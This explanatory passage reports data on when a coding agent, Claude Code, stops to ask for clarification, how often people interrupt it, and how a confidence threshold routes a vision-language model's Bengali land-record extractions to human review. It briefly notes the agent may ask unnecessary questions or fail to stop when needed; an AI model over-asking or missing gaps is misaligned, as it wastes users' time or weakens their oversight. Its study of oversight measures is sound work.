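Few companies have published the precision and recall of their flags on live traffic. The largest set of deployment data is about when a coding agent decides to stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

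Anthropic suggests that Claude therefore has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. According to Claude's own classification, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to ask about a vague or incomplete request in 13%. In another 12% it lacked a password or other access, which means it was blocked more than unsure.

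The data also include signs of questions the agent might have asked but didn't. The most common reason people interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. To calculate flag recall from these interruptions, someone would have to judge in each case whether Claude should have noticed the gap.

It matters more that an agent stops on its own when people supervise it less closely. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying attention.

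*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* describes a rule already in use for document extraction. People review every page, and the confidence score determines how thoroughly. A page can skip full review only if every field has a confidence of at least 0.99. On test sets rather than live traffic, 19 of the 2,702 pages that met this condition were wrong (0.7%), and 97.2% of all wrong pages went to full review.

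The saving depended heavily on the type of record. On the task that included landowners' details, those details reached 0.99 on only 0.6% of pages, so nearly every record still got a full review. Staff check the owners' names against national identity records, and the model's draft mainly saves them typing.
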